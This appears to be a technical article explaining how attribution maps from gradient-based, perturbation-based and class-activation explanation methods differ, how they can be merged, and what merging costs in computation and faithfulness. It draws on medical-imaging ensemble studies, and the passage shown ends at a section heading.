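# Merging attribution maps from different explanation methods: cost, stability and quality

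## What attribution maps show and why methods disagree

An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each pixel or region of an input by how much it contributed to one of a machine-learning model's predictions. When a network labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", for example, the map is usually a heatmap over the X-ray, brightest where the image counted most towards that label. Developers use these maps to check whether a model relies on, say, the lung or a hospital's marker in the corner of the film. A map describes the model's behaviour on one image. It is not evidence about the illness, and a bright patch does not mean that the tissue there caused anything.

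Dozens of methods produce attribution maps, and two methods often give quite different maps of the same prediction. Some researchers therefore compute several maps (the member maps), put them on a common scale and combine them into a single merged map, hoping that the peculiarities of each method cancel and the shared evidence remains. This is reasonable if the differences are noise around one true answer, but much less so if each method measures something different. Most member maps come from gradient-based methods, perturbation-based methods or class activation mapping, and these three families compute different things.

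### Gradient-based methods

An image classifier is a function f that turns an input x, a list of pixel values, into a score f(x) for some class. A gradient-based method propagates backwards from that score to the pixels. The plainest version takes the slope of the score with respect to each pixel i:

φᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

Many users keep only the absolute values. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented this map for image classifiers. Computing the map takes a single backward pass.

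A gradient map shows how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, which can differ greatly from how much the pixel has already contributed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, illustrates this with a one-feature model, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), at x = 1. Raising the feature from 0 to 1 increases the output by about 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034 because the curve has flattened. The gradient map therefore marks the feature as nearly irrelevant, even though it produced the whole increase. This effect is called saturation. The gradients of deep networks can also change wildly between almost identical inputs, which makes plain gradient maps speckled and unstable.

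Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with saturation by averaging the slope along a path. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there" (often a black image), and the method moves in a straight line from x′ to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a sum over about 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. In the one-feature example, the result is the full 0.993. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The map therefore depends on the choice of baseline. Because each score includes the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a black pixel scores zero with a black baseline, however much the model depends on its being black.

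SmoothGrad deals with the speckle. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes the gradient map of every noisy copy and averages the maps:

φ = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution of width σ

SmoothGrad's averaging cancels most of the noise in the gradients and keeps the main signal, but it makes local scores slightly less precise, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Sarpong and Commey show that averaging signed gradients gives the true gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while averaging absolute values, as many do, does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. Averaging does not fix saturation either, because a function that is flat over the whole range of the noise still has a small average slope. The original paper, *SmoothGrad* (2017), also applied the averaging to Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad is already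 a merger in the sense used here, but the maps it merges all come from the same method.

### Perturbation-based methods

A perturbation-based method never looks inside the model. It hides or alters parts of the input and records what happens to the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this by occlusion: the researchers covered one portion of the image at a time and watched the classifier's output. Later work usually describes the cover as a grey square that slides across the image. For a patch p the score is

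φₚ = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

The score measures the effect of removing one patch while everything else remains in view, so it can miss features that can replace each other. Suppose a classifier recognises a car by its headlights and either headlight is enough. Covering only one barely changes the prediction, so both headlights score near zero even though the prediction depends on them.

RISE, a method that uses random masks, gets partly around this. It multiplies the image by thousands of masks that each leave a random part visible, and averages the masks with the model's score as weight:

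φᵢ = (1/N) · Σₙ f(x under mask n) · zₙᵢ / p

Here zₙᵢ is how visible pixel i is in mask n, and p is the probability that a pixel stays visible. A pixel scores high if the class score tends to be high in the runs that show it. LIME divides the image into superpixels, patches of similar colour or texture. It switches off random subsets of them and fits a linear model g to the outputs, minimising the squared error Σ π(z)·(f(x_z) − g(z))² plus a penalty for complexity, where z lists which superpixels are on and π(z) gives more weight to samples close to the original image. The coefficients of g are the superpixels' scores. A linear model cannot express that two superpixels matter only together, so it spreads such effects over their individual scores. Both methods sample at random, so their maps are noisy when they use few passes.

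All of these methods must fill in the part of the image they remove. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, warn that covering tissue on a slide with a black or single-coloured patch creates an artefact that distorts the resulting map. Because the model was not trained on such images, part of the drop in its score may come from the unfamiliar patch rather than the lost evidence. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested the effect of these settings on maps for networks that detect floods in satellite radar images. They varied the size and shape of the patches and compared five ways of filling them, including the channel minimum, a class mean and shuffled pixels. For the same model and image, different settings produced ambiguous and sometimes contradictory maps.

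### Class activation maps

Image networks of the convolutional kind pass an image through layers, and a late layer consists of a stack of small grids, its feature maps, each of which marks where some learned pattern occurs. A class activation map (CAM) is a weighted sum of these grids. Grad-CAM, the best-known variant, obtains the weight αₖ of grid Aᵏ by averaging the gradient of the class score over the grid:

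L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ(i, j) ), with αₖ = the mean over all positions of ∂f / ∂Aᵏ(i, j)

After ReLU sets negative values to zero, upsampling enlarges the small grid to the size of the image. Variants differ mainly in how they compute the weights. Score-CAM, for instance, uses no gradients. It turns each feature map into a soft mask over the image and derives the map's weight from the class score of the masked image, which makes it partly a perturbation method.

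A CAM shows where in the image the late layer holds patterns that count towards the class. Its grid is coarse, so a thin fracture or a small lesion can disappear into one cell. The ReLU removes evidence against the class. Grad-CAM also averages the gradient over the grid, which discards where each pattern mattered, so it can highlight places that did not affect the score. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by skipping the averaging, but its maps are somewhat less smooth.

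### Why correct methods give different maps

Consider an image with four regions, A to D, and three raw maps of one prediction.

| Region | Gradient | Occlusion | CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.008 | 4 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.004 | 5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.006 | 0 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.002 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Order | A, C, B, D | B, A, D, C | A, B, C, D |

The three columns are on different scales, which any merger has to deal with first, but they also rank the regions differently. This can happen even when every method works correctly. Region C has the second-steepest slope, yet covering it does not change the score. This would happen if C were already nearly the same grey as the patch. Region B has a modest slope, but removing it has the largest effect, which is the pattern saturation produces. The CAM gives B a middling score because it measures a third quantity, the presence of late-layer patterns.

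Researchers often measure such differences with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Here it is 0.8 between gradient and CAM, 0.6 between occlusion and CAM, and exactly 0 between gradient and occlusion.

Changing the settings of a single method can also produce disagreement. Sarpong and Commey take the model f = x₁ · x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives (0, 1), since only the second feature changes along the path. Each answer is correct for its baseline. Occlusion with zero would give (1, 1), because removing either feature reduces the output to 0, so the scores add up to twice the output. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share a baseline, path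 and way of removing features; otherwise it reflects those choices.

Merging attribution maps can mean averaging a slope, a removal effect and a layer activation. Unlike an average of three noisy readings of one quantity, this average has no obvious meaning of its own, so anyone who uses it has to show by testing that it is useful.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Twenty-four thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable.

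The team then compared six methods on tabular, text and image data: plain gradient, gradient × input (the slope times the pixel's value), Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP resembles LIME but weights its samples so that the coefficients become Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff. On images, the rank correlation was 0.8977 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored superpixels, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which were compared pixel by pixel. Part of that gap probably arises because a few dozen superpixels are far easier to put in a common order than tens of thousands of pixels. The image experiments did not compare any gradient map with a perturbation map and included no CAM, so they do not show how far the three families agree with one another.

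Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. Merging the explanations is one way to handle such conflicts.

*Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study on blood smears, reports a similar pattern across different families of methods. Rank correlations were 0.57 between Grad-CAM and LIME, 0.51 between Grad-CAM and SHAP (the family that includes KernelSHAP), and 0.48 between LIME and SHAP. In one detection, Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact at the edge of the image, LIME highlighted the body of the parasite, and SHAP spread its scores over the whole area. A pilot study can't estimate these correlations precisely, but moderate agreement with occasional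 outright conflict is about what one would expect from methods that measure related quantities.

Gradient methods split into two groups according to their formulas. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.96 between Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, which both multiply by the input, but a correlation of −0.35 between Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient in one configuration. Krishna and colleagues had earlier found the same two groups in their tabular data. Merging Integrated Gradients with gradient × input would therefore add little beyond either map alone, and their agreement is weak evidence that both are right, because near-identical maps share their errors.

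Measured agreement also depends on the threshold for counting a conflict and on how smooth the maps are. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), another malaria study, flags pixels where two maps differ by more than a threshold. A low threshold flags pixels scattered across the image, while a high one flags only the largest conflicts. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) suggests that Grad-CAM maps may correlate well partly because enlarging a small grid spreads similar values over large areas. The same study compared maps across network architectures and found mostly low to moderate correlations, far below the consistency within one architecture. Maps from a model ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models into one prediction, therefore differ even when the same method produces them all.

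Even closely related attribution methods can lead to opposite conclusions about a model. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks on chest X-rays and measured how much the maps of 2,430 correctly classified images changed during fine-tuning. They measured the overlap between the earlier and later maps, where 1 means no change. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 scored higher than DenseNet201 (0.777 to 0.699), but with Grad-CAM++, another method from the CAM family, it scored lower (0.643 to 0.690). Elangovan and Ting argue that practitioners should look for networks whose explanations are stable under several methods before deployment, rather than aggregate conflicting maps afterwards. This advice is of little use to someone who must explain a model already in service, but the concern behind it is still valid,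 because a merged map alone doesn't show whether the original maps agreed.

### Measures of quality

Nobody knows the true attribution map of a real network, so researchers judge maps with indirect measures. These measures assess different qualities, and a method that ranks first on one often ranks last on another.

**Deletion**, or pixel flipping, removes regions from highest to lowest attribution and tracks the class score. If the score starts at 0.9 and removing the top region of one map lowers it to 0.3, while removing the top region of another lowers it only to 0.8, the first map does better at that step. The result is the area under the whole curve, and lower is better. Insertion adds regions to a blank or blurred image in the same order, and a higher area is better. Both tests use only the order of the regions, not their attribution values. Like the perturbation methods, they also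 depend on what replaces the missing regions.

**Infidelity** does use the values. For a random change I to the input, the map predicts that the output will fall by the sum of each pixel's change times its score, written Iᵀφ. Infidelity is the mean squared gap between that prediction and the observed fall:

INFD = E[ ( Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

If a trial darkens a region by 2 and the map gives that region a score of 0.5, the predicted fall in the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the output actually falls by 3, the trial contributes (1 − 3)² = 4 to the error. Lower error is better, and multiplying the map by a constant is enough to change it.

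**Sensitivity** is the largest change in the map that a very small change in the input can bring about:

SENS = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y within a small distance r of x

A lower maximum sensitivity means a more stable map, but a map that never changes scores zero and explains nothing. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a maximum sensitivity of 1.448 for the plain gradient, 1.203 for Integrated Gradients and 0.735 for SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies. Sarpong and Commey review a result by Yeh and colleagues that smoothing a map over neighbouring inputs lowers its sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not increase its infidelity, so a map can become more stable without becoming less faithful.

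**Localisation** compares the map with a human annotation. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel lies inside the box a person drew around the object. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area the map and annotation share by the total area they cover. If each marks 10 pixels and 6 coincide, the IoU is 6/14, or about 0.43. In the malaria pilot, Grad-CAM reached an IoU of 0.79 with the marked parasites of one species and 0.73 with those of another. A high score means that the map looks sensible to an expert, but if the model relies on the background, a faithful map should score badly.

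**Sparseness** is the degree to which a map concentrates its score in few places. A common measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. For d non-negative scores it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |φᵢ − φⱼ| / (2d · Σᵢ φᵢ)

For a map of four regions, G is 0 when all the scores are equal and 0.75, its maximum, when a single region has the entire score. A sparse map is easier to read but may still highlight the wrong regions.

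**The parameter randomisation test** is less demanding than the other measures. It replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer or all together, and computes the map again. If the map looks much the same as before, it cannot have depended on anything the network learned. A map that changes passes the test but may still be of no use for the task at hand. Adebayo and colleagues, who proposed the test, found that it is failed by guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that blocks negative signals during the backward pass. Its crisp maps barely change when the weights are randomised. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients pass. The evidence for the Grad-CAM family is mixed, and Sarpong and Commey list no randomisation result for LIME or RISE.

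## What merging saves and what it costs

A merged map costs as much as all of its member maps together, plus the merging step. If method j needs cⱼ passes per map and someone runs it on nⱼ models, the total for one image is

C = Σⱼ nⱼ · cⱼ + C(merge)

The merging step itself usually adds negligible computation. Averaging 15 maps of 224 × 224 pixels takes about 750,000 additions, while a single pass through a modern image network takes billions of operations. Merging takes substantial computation only if it runs the model again, for instance to tune the weights of the member maps against a quality score. A merged map takes at least as much computation as its most computationally intensive member, so the claim that merging saves computation makes sense only relative to what the merged map replaces.

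### How many passes each method needs

Sarpong and Commey list the computational complexity of the common methods but don't give typical settings. The table below follows theirs for some of these methods and adds a row for occlusion and a column of examples.

| Method | Passes per map | Kind of pass | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient × input, Grad-CAM | 1 | forward and backward | 1 |
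| SmoothGrad | one per noisy copy | forward and backward | 50 copies: 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | one per step on the path | forward and backward | 50 steps: 50 |
| Occlusion | one per patch position | forward | 22 × 22 positions: 484 |
| Score-CAM | one per feature map | forward | 2,048 feature maps: 2,048 |
| LIME, RISE | one per random mask | forward | 4,000 masks: 4,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ᵈ for d regions | forward | 20 regions: 1,048,576 |

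The occlusion example uses the settings of Kowsar (2026), a benchmark of 11 explanation methods. A 10 × 10 pixel window moves across the image in steps of 10 pixels, which gives 22 × 22 = 484 positions on a 224 × 224 image. Halving the step to 5 pixels gives 43 × 43 = 1,849 positions, so a finer occlusion map soon needs as much computation as a map from random masks.

The number of passes is a rough measure of computation. A backward pass to the pixels takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so 50 steps of Integrated Gradients are equivalent to roughly 100 forward passes, and RISE with 4,000 masks takes about 40 times as much computation, rather than 80. Running time also depends on how many passes run at once. A graphics processor with enough memory can process many RISE masks, noisy copies or path steps in parallel, because they do not depend on one another. Measured times, such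 as those for Fusion-CAM, which merges class activation maps, therefore reflect the hardware and batch size as well as the number of passes.

A plain gradient, a Grad-CAM map and a 50-step Integrated Gradients map take 52 passes together, about 1/77 of the 4,000 that RISE needs. Merging these three maps instead of running RISE on every image therefore saves nearly all of that computation. Unlike RISE, however, none of the three measures the effect of removing a region, so only a test on the model in question can show whether the merged map is an adequate substitute.

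An alternative to merging is to train a second network to predict the best mask for an image directly, a method by Dabkowski and Gal that Sarpong and Commey describe. Once trained, the second network produces a map almost instantly, but users have to verify it as well as the one being explained.

### Merging instead of explaining an ensemble

Many medical systems use a model ensemble, and their developers want one attribution map for its joint prediction. They can explain the ensemble as a single large model, or explain each model separately and merge the maps.

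In *Ensembling EfficientNets for the Classification and Interpretation of Histopathology Images*, Kallipolitis, Revelos and Maglogiannis (2021) joined the last feature maps of three image networks, EfficientNets B1, B2 and B3, and trained one classifier on the combined features to recognise breast and colon cancer in tissue images. They then applied Grad-CAM to the joined network. Of the individual networks, only B1 and B2 highlighted the lower right corner of one breast image, and only B1 and B3 highlighted the upper left. The ensemble's map covered both areas.

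Pathologists who inspected the maps mostly agreed with the highlighted regions. However, some maps marked dark artefacts, and the method highlighted nothing useful when the whole image showed malignant tissue. The pathologists didn't score the maps, so their review can't show how much the ensemble's map improved on the three single maps.

Two of the same researchers later co-wrote *Ensembling to Leverage the Interpretability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2023), which merges the saliency maps of several base models as an alternative way of combining what the models have learned. The three researchers claim that merging reduces computation and allows maps of various origins to be combined. After four tests on three image datasets, two medical and one generic, they conclude that it improves interpretability. Zafeiriou's 2022 master's thesis on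 the same work, which has the same title, reports benefits from both the ensemble and the merger. Neither abstract includes a figure for the saving in computation or a baseline for comparison, so the size of the saving remains unverified.

The second claimed advantage is easy to believe. To propagate a gradient through an ensemble, a developer needs all its models in one piece of software, with access to their internals. Merging needs only the finished maps, so a developer can combine a Grad-CAM map of one network with an occlusion map of another that runs on someone else's server.

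The claim that merging reduces computation is harder to explain. Running Grad-CAM on the joined network of Kallipolitis and colleagues requires a forward and backward pass through all three EfficientNets, and so does making three separate Grad-CAM maps. Merging the maps avoids training the joint classifier, but each network then needs its own classifier. Any saving in passes must come from running fewer methods or fewer models.

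### When the average map is the ensemble's map

For many methods the two routes lead to exactly the same map. Suppose that an ensemble averages the scores of M models:

F(x) = (1/M) · Σₘ fₘ(x)

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

∂F/∂xᵢ = (1/M) · Σₘ ∂fₘ/∂xᵢ

The right-hand side is the plain average of the M gradient maps, signs included. The left-hand side is the gradient map of the ensemble.

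For Integrated Gradients, the path and the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) depend only on the input and the baseline. If every model uses the same baseline, the average of the M maps is therefore again the ensemble's map. For RISE one can substitute F into its formula:

φᵢ(F) = (1/N) · Σₙ F(x under mask n) · zₙᵢ / p = (1/M) · Σₘ φᵢ(fₘ)

This holds exactly if all models use the same N masks. With different random masks for each model, it holds only on average over many draws. Shapley values split in the same way because they are weighted sums of differences between model outputs, with weights that do not depend on the model.

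Sarpong and Commey list this property as the linearity axiom and say that most of the methods in the table above have it, including LIME. LIME's coefficients are linear in the model's outputs if every model gets the same samples and a plain least-squares fit. But if the fit includes a penalty that drops weak superpixels, LIME may drop different ones for different models, and then the equality fails.

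The average of five Integrated Gradients maps from five models, computed with one baseline and with signs kept, is the Integrated Gradients map of the models' averaged output. The merged map therefore has a clear meaning, which an average over different methods lacks, and it needs no defence as a new kind of explanation.

Explaining an ensemble's models one at a time and merging their maps takes as many passes as explaining the whole ensemble at once. With 50-step Integrated Gradients, a five-model ensemble takes 250 passes either way, because each of the five models runs at each of the 50 steps. Explaining the models separately does save memory, because the computer can load one model, compute its map, store it and move on to the next, instead of holding all five models and their intermediate values at once.

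Stored maps also make later changes cheaper. When a sixth model joins an ensemble of five, the new average is

φ(new) = (5 · φ(old) + φ(f₆)) / 6

With a 4,000-pass method, this update takes 4,000 passes, whereas explaining the enlarged ensemble from scratch would take 24,000. Dropping a model takes no passes, since its stored map can be removed from the average. A map of 224 × 224 values takes up about 200 kilobytes, so storage is rarely an obstacle. Merging saves these passes only if the ensemble changes and somebody needs new maps for old images, which is plausible in an audit of a hospital's archive but unusual in daily use.

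### Steps that break the equality

Most mergers include at least one step that makes the average differ from the ensemble's map, most often taking absolute values. Suppose a pixel has a gradient of +0.3 in one model and −0.3 in another. The signed average is 0, which is correct for the ensemble because making the pixel slightly brighter raises one score as much as it lowers the other, so the averaged output does not change. The average of the absolute values is 0.3, which indicates that each model responds to the pixel. This may be useful to know, but it does not describe the ensemble's output.

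The ReLU in Grad-CAM has a similar effect. Sarpong and Commey mark Grad-CAM as linear, but only the weighted sum of feature maps is linear, not the ReLU that follows it. If one model gives a grid cell +0.6 and another gives it −0.4, averaging first and then applying ReLU yields 0.1, while applying ReLU to each map first yields (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3. The average of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the average, and the same is true of ReLU. In both cases, the merged map can therefore overstate a region's importance to the ensemble but never understate it, and it overstates most where the models give the region opposite signs.

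Some researchers take absolute values so that opposite signs do not cancel. *Clinically Interpretable Deep Learning for Differentiating Vitiligo and Postinflammatory Hypopigmentation* describes merging Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps for two skin conditions that both leave pale patches. The researchers resized the three maps to a common resolution, took the absolute values of the Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps, and scaled everything to the range from 0 to 1. Because these maps come from different methods, there was no equality to preserve. If a team uses the same procedure to merge maps from several models, however, it removes cancellation that really takes place in the ensemble's output.

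Scaling each map separately also breaks the equality, because it discards how strongly each model responds. Suppose model 1 gives regions P and Q scores of 0.90 and 0.10, while model 2, whose output barely reacts to either region, gives them 0.01 and 0.03. The average is 0.455 for P and 0.065 for Q, so P matters far more to the ensemble. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 before averaging changes the scores to (1, 0) for model 1 and (0, 1) for model 2, so P and Q tie. This gives each model equal influence on the merged map. Some users may want that, especially if a model's raw scale is arbitrary, but an ensemble that averages scores does not work that way.

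Finally, the ensemble itself may not take a plain average. If it combines the scores through some smooth function H, the chain rule gives

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σₘ (∂H/∂fₘ) · (∂fₘ/∂xᵢ)

The ensemble's gradient is still a weighted sum of the models' gradients, but the weights change from image to image. Someone who has stored the signed gradient maps and knows H can still reconstruct the ensemble's gradient exactly. This does not work for Integrated Gradients, because the weights also change along the path.

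Even averaging probabilities involves such weights if the stored maps explain raw scores. A numerical example in *Artificial intelligence-based cardiac transthyretin amyloidosis detection and scoring in scintigraphy imaging*, a study of heart scans, shows how much they can matter. Three models assign class 0 the probabilities 0.45, 0.95 and 0.48. Their average is 0.627, so the ensemble predicts class 0, but only because of the second model. With two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two raw scores, so the three weights are 0.2475, 0.0475 and 0.2496. The second model has about a fifth of the weight of either of the others because its confidence again causes saturation. Averaging the raw-score gradients would weight the three models equally, so the result would differ from the gradient of the ensemble's probability, but neither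 map would show that the second model decided the prediction.

If the same three models vote instead, class 1 wins by two votes to one. A vote changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient-based methods cannot explain it. For this case, Ntampakis (2026) uses Fusion Grad-CAM, which merges the Grad-CAM maps of only the models that voted with the majority and weights them by confidence. In the example, it would use the first and third models and leave out the second, the most confident of the three. This matches how the vote was decided and avoids the passes needed for the outvoted model's map, but a reader of the merged map would not learn that one model strongly disagreed.

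Decision trees raise the same difficulty. *Automated Multi-label Classification of Eleven Retinal Diseases* (2025) trained six networks to each score eleven diseases, then passed the resulting 66 numbers to XGBoost, which builds its predictions from many decision trees. The paper made heatmaps for individual networks with gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. For the ensemble, it reported only how much XGBoost relied on each of the 66 inputs. Those values can show that one network acts as a specialist for a disease, but not where in the image the evidence lies.

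A perturbation-based method could produce a true map of such an ensemble, because it needs only the final output. With 484 occlusion positions and six networks, that would take 2,904 forward passes per image, plus running the trees, which takes very little compute. Occluding the image for each network separately would take as many passes but would not explain the ensemble's final decision.

### An ensemble study in ophthalmology

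Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021) merged maps across models in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*. They trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina and active macular degeneration in cross-sectional scans. For each task they built one ensemble of five ResNet50 networks and one of five InceptionV3 networks, 20 networks in all, and computed maps with 14 methods, most of them based on or related to gradients.

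Twelve of the methods need one pass each. For accuracy, the team used 256 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and 256 steps for Integrated Gradients, despite the extra computation. A single image therefore takes 12 + 2 × 256 = 524 passes per network and 2,620 per ensemble. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients account for almost 98% of the total.

Ayhan and colleagues merged the five maps from each method by scaling the absolute values within each map to the range from 0 to 1 and averaging the maps. By the reasoning above, the result is not an exact explanation of the ensemble's output, although they use it as one. They rescaled because raw scores differed greatly between methods and architectures. Ordinary scaling left the maps too sparse to read easily, so they replaced it with a non-linear version that enlarges the highlighted regions. They tuned the enlargement to best match ophthalmologists' annotations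 and then judged the maps against those annotations, so the reported agreement is probably somewhat optimistic.

The individual networks relied on different parts of the image. In one retinal photograph, the first two ResNets responded to a soft exudate, a pale lesion typical of the disease, and the other three did not. All five classified the image correctly, and their accuracies on external data were between 0.842 and 0.859. Zafeiriou's thesis calls it plausible that a model with better predictions also produces more accurate explanations, but at least among these networks, which had nearly equal accuracy, accuracy was a poor guide to what the map would show.

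Ayhan and colleagues consider the merged maps better informed than those of single networks because they combine these different views, and they support this with example images. Their statistical tests compare methods and architectures using only ensemble maps, so the tests do not measure what merging added.

More passes did not reliably improve the match with the annotations. For diabetic retinopathy, guided backpropagation with one pass per network did about as well as SmoothGrad with 256, and both beat the other twelve methods, including Integrated Gradients with 256. For macular degeneration, guided backpropagation significantly outperformed SmoothGrad. But guided backpropagation fails the parameter randomisation test, so it may have done well partly because it traces visible structures, such as the edges of lesions, that ophthalmologists also mark. Its close match with the annotations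 is therefore weak evidence that the maps show what the networks used.

Testing the maps took more computation than making them. In the deletion test for the cross-sectional scans, the team replaced small patches with noise, four at a time, and ran the ensemble again after each step. Replacing the whole scan would have taken 3,520 steps, so they stopped after 880. With five networks, testing one map of one scan still took 4,400 forward passes. Testing that scan's maps from all 14 methods took 61,600 passes, compared with 2,620 to compute them. An estimate of the computation needed for merging can miss most of it if it leaves out the tests.

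### Running only part of the grid

Merging saves passes when the alternative is to run every method on every model. Suppose that a team has five models and three methods, which need 1, 50 and 4,000 passes per map. These could be a plain gradient, 50-step Integrated Gradients and RISE. The full grid of 15 maps takes

5 · (1 + 50 + 4,000) = 20,255 passes

The team could instead run the costly method on one model and each of the others on two, and merge the resulting five maps:

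1 · 4,000 + 2 · 50 + 2 · 1 = 4,102 passes

That is about a fifth of the full computation. Counting a backward pass as an extra forward pass changes the totals to 20,510 and 4,204, but not the proportion.

Nearly all of the saving comes from running the most compute-intensive method on one model instead of five, which saves 16,000 passes. Cutting back the other two methods saves only 153, so the team could keep running them on all five models with almost no extra computation.

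| Plan | Models per method (1, 50 and 4,000 passes) | Maps | Passes | Share of full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 20,255 | 100% |
| Sparse grid | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 4,102 | 20% |
| Cheap methods everywhere | 5, 5, 1 | 11 | 4,255 | 21% |

With a sparse grid, differences between models can become impossible to distinguish from differences between methods. Suppose the team spreads the five maps so that each model gets one. After scaling, RISE gives a region a score of 0.8 on model A, Integrated Gradients gives it 0.5 on models B and C, and the gradient gives it 0.4 on D and E. RISE may score this region higher than the other methods do, whatever the model, or model A may rely on the region more than the other models do. Both explanations fit all five scores, and no way of merging the maps can show which is correct.

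Computing all five maps on models A and B avoids part of this problem. The team can compare all three methods on A, and can compare A with B under the two methods that run on both. But the merged map then leaves out C, D and E, so it no longer represents the ensemble that made the prediction.

If the team runs the two methods that take less compute on all five models, and RISE only on model A, it can see how the five models differ under two methods and how the three methods differ on model A. It still has to assume that RISE differs from the other two methods in the same way on every model. Statisticians call this assuming no interaction between model and method.

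Two studies give good reason to doubt that assumption. Ayhan and colleagues tested for such an interaction in how well maps matched annotations and found a strong one in both tasks, with the better method depending on the architecture. Elangovan and Ting found that switching from one CAM variant to another reversed the order of two networks on chest X-rays. Both studies compared different architectures, so the assumption may be safer for five copies of one architecture trained from different starting points. Even among such copies, however, Ayhan and colleagues saw networks attend to different lesions.

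The team can check the assumption without running the full grid on every image. If it runs RISE on all five models for one image in twenty, chosen at random, the average rises by 16,000 / 20 = 800 passes, to 5,055 per image, about a quarter of the passes the full grid requires. The team can then use those images to check whether model A's RISE maps resemble those of the other four models. If they do not, the merged maps of the remaining images depend heavily on which model was used for RISE.

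## Choosing the maps and putting them on one scale

A team can also save passes by leaving out maps that add nothing to the merged map. Some attribution methods produce nearly identical maps, and a few produce maps that barely depend on the model. The team then has to bring the chosen maps to one resolution, decide how to handle negative values and rescale them. Each of these steps can change which regions rank highest.

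### Methods that repeat one another

If two member maps are nearly identical, the team spends compute on both and the average counts the information they share twice. One example involves layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output score and divides it, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that one version, ε-LRP, gives the same map as gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. On such a network, an equal-weight average of ε-LRP, gradient × input and occlusion gives two-thirds of the weight to the same map.

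DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input, has a similar relation to Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the whole network along a path, while DeepLIFT takes the average slope of each nonlinearity and combines these averages in one backward pass. In the earlier one-feature model, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the average slope between 0 and 1 is 0.993. DeepLIFT computes this value in one step, while Integrated Gradients takes dozens of steps to approximate it. The two methods can differ in deeper networks because the average of a product generally doesn't equal the product of the averages.

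Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated Integrated Gradients well, though not on recurrent networks, whose gates multiply signals together. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) also says that the two methods give highly similar scores for most models and that DeepLIFT is often much faster. A merged map for an ordinary image classifier therefore seldom needs both methods. Choosing DeepLIFT over 50-step Integrated Gradients saves nearly 50 passes per map.

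A team can look for duplicates by computing all candidate maps on a few dozen images and correlating every pair. If every pair in a group of methods correlates above a threshold such as 0.95, the team keeps only the method that needs the fewest passes. The threshold is arbitrary, and the check has to be repeated for each new architecture because methods that match on one may differ on another. If the team has already computed all the maps, it can average within each group and then average the groups, which at least removes the double counting.

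### Maps of the image instead of the model

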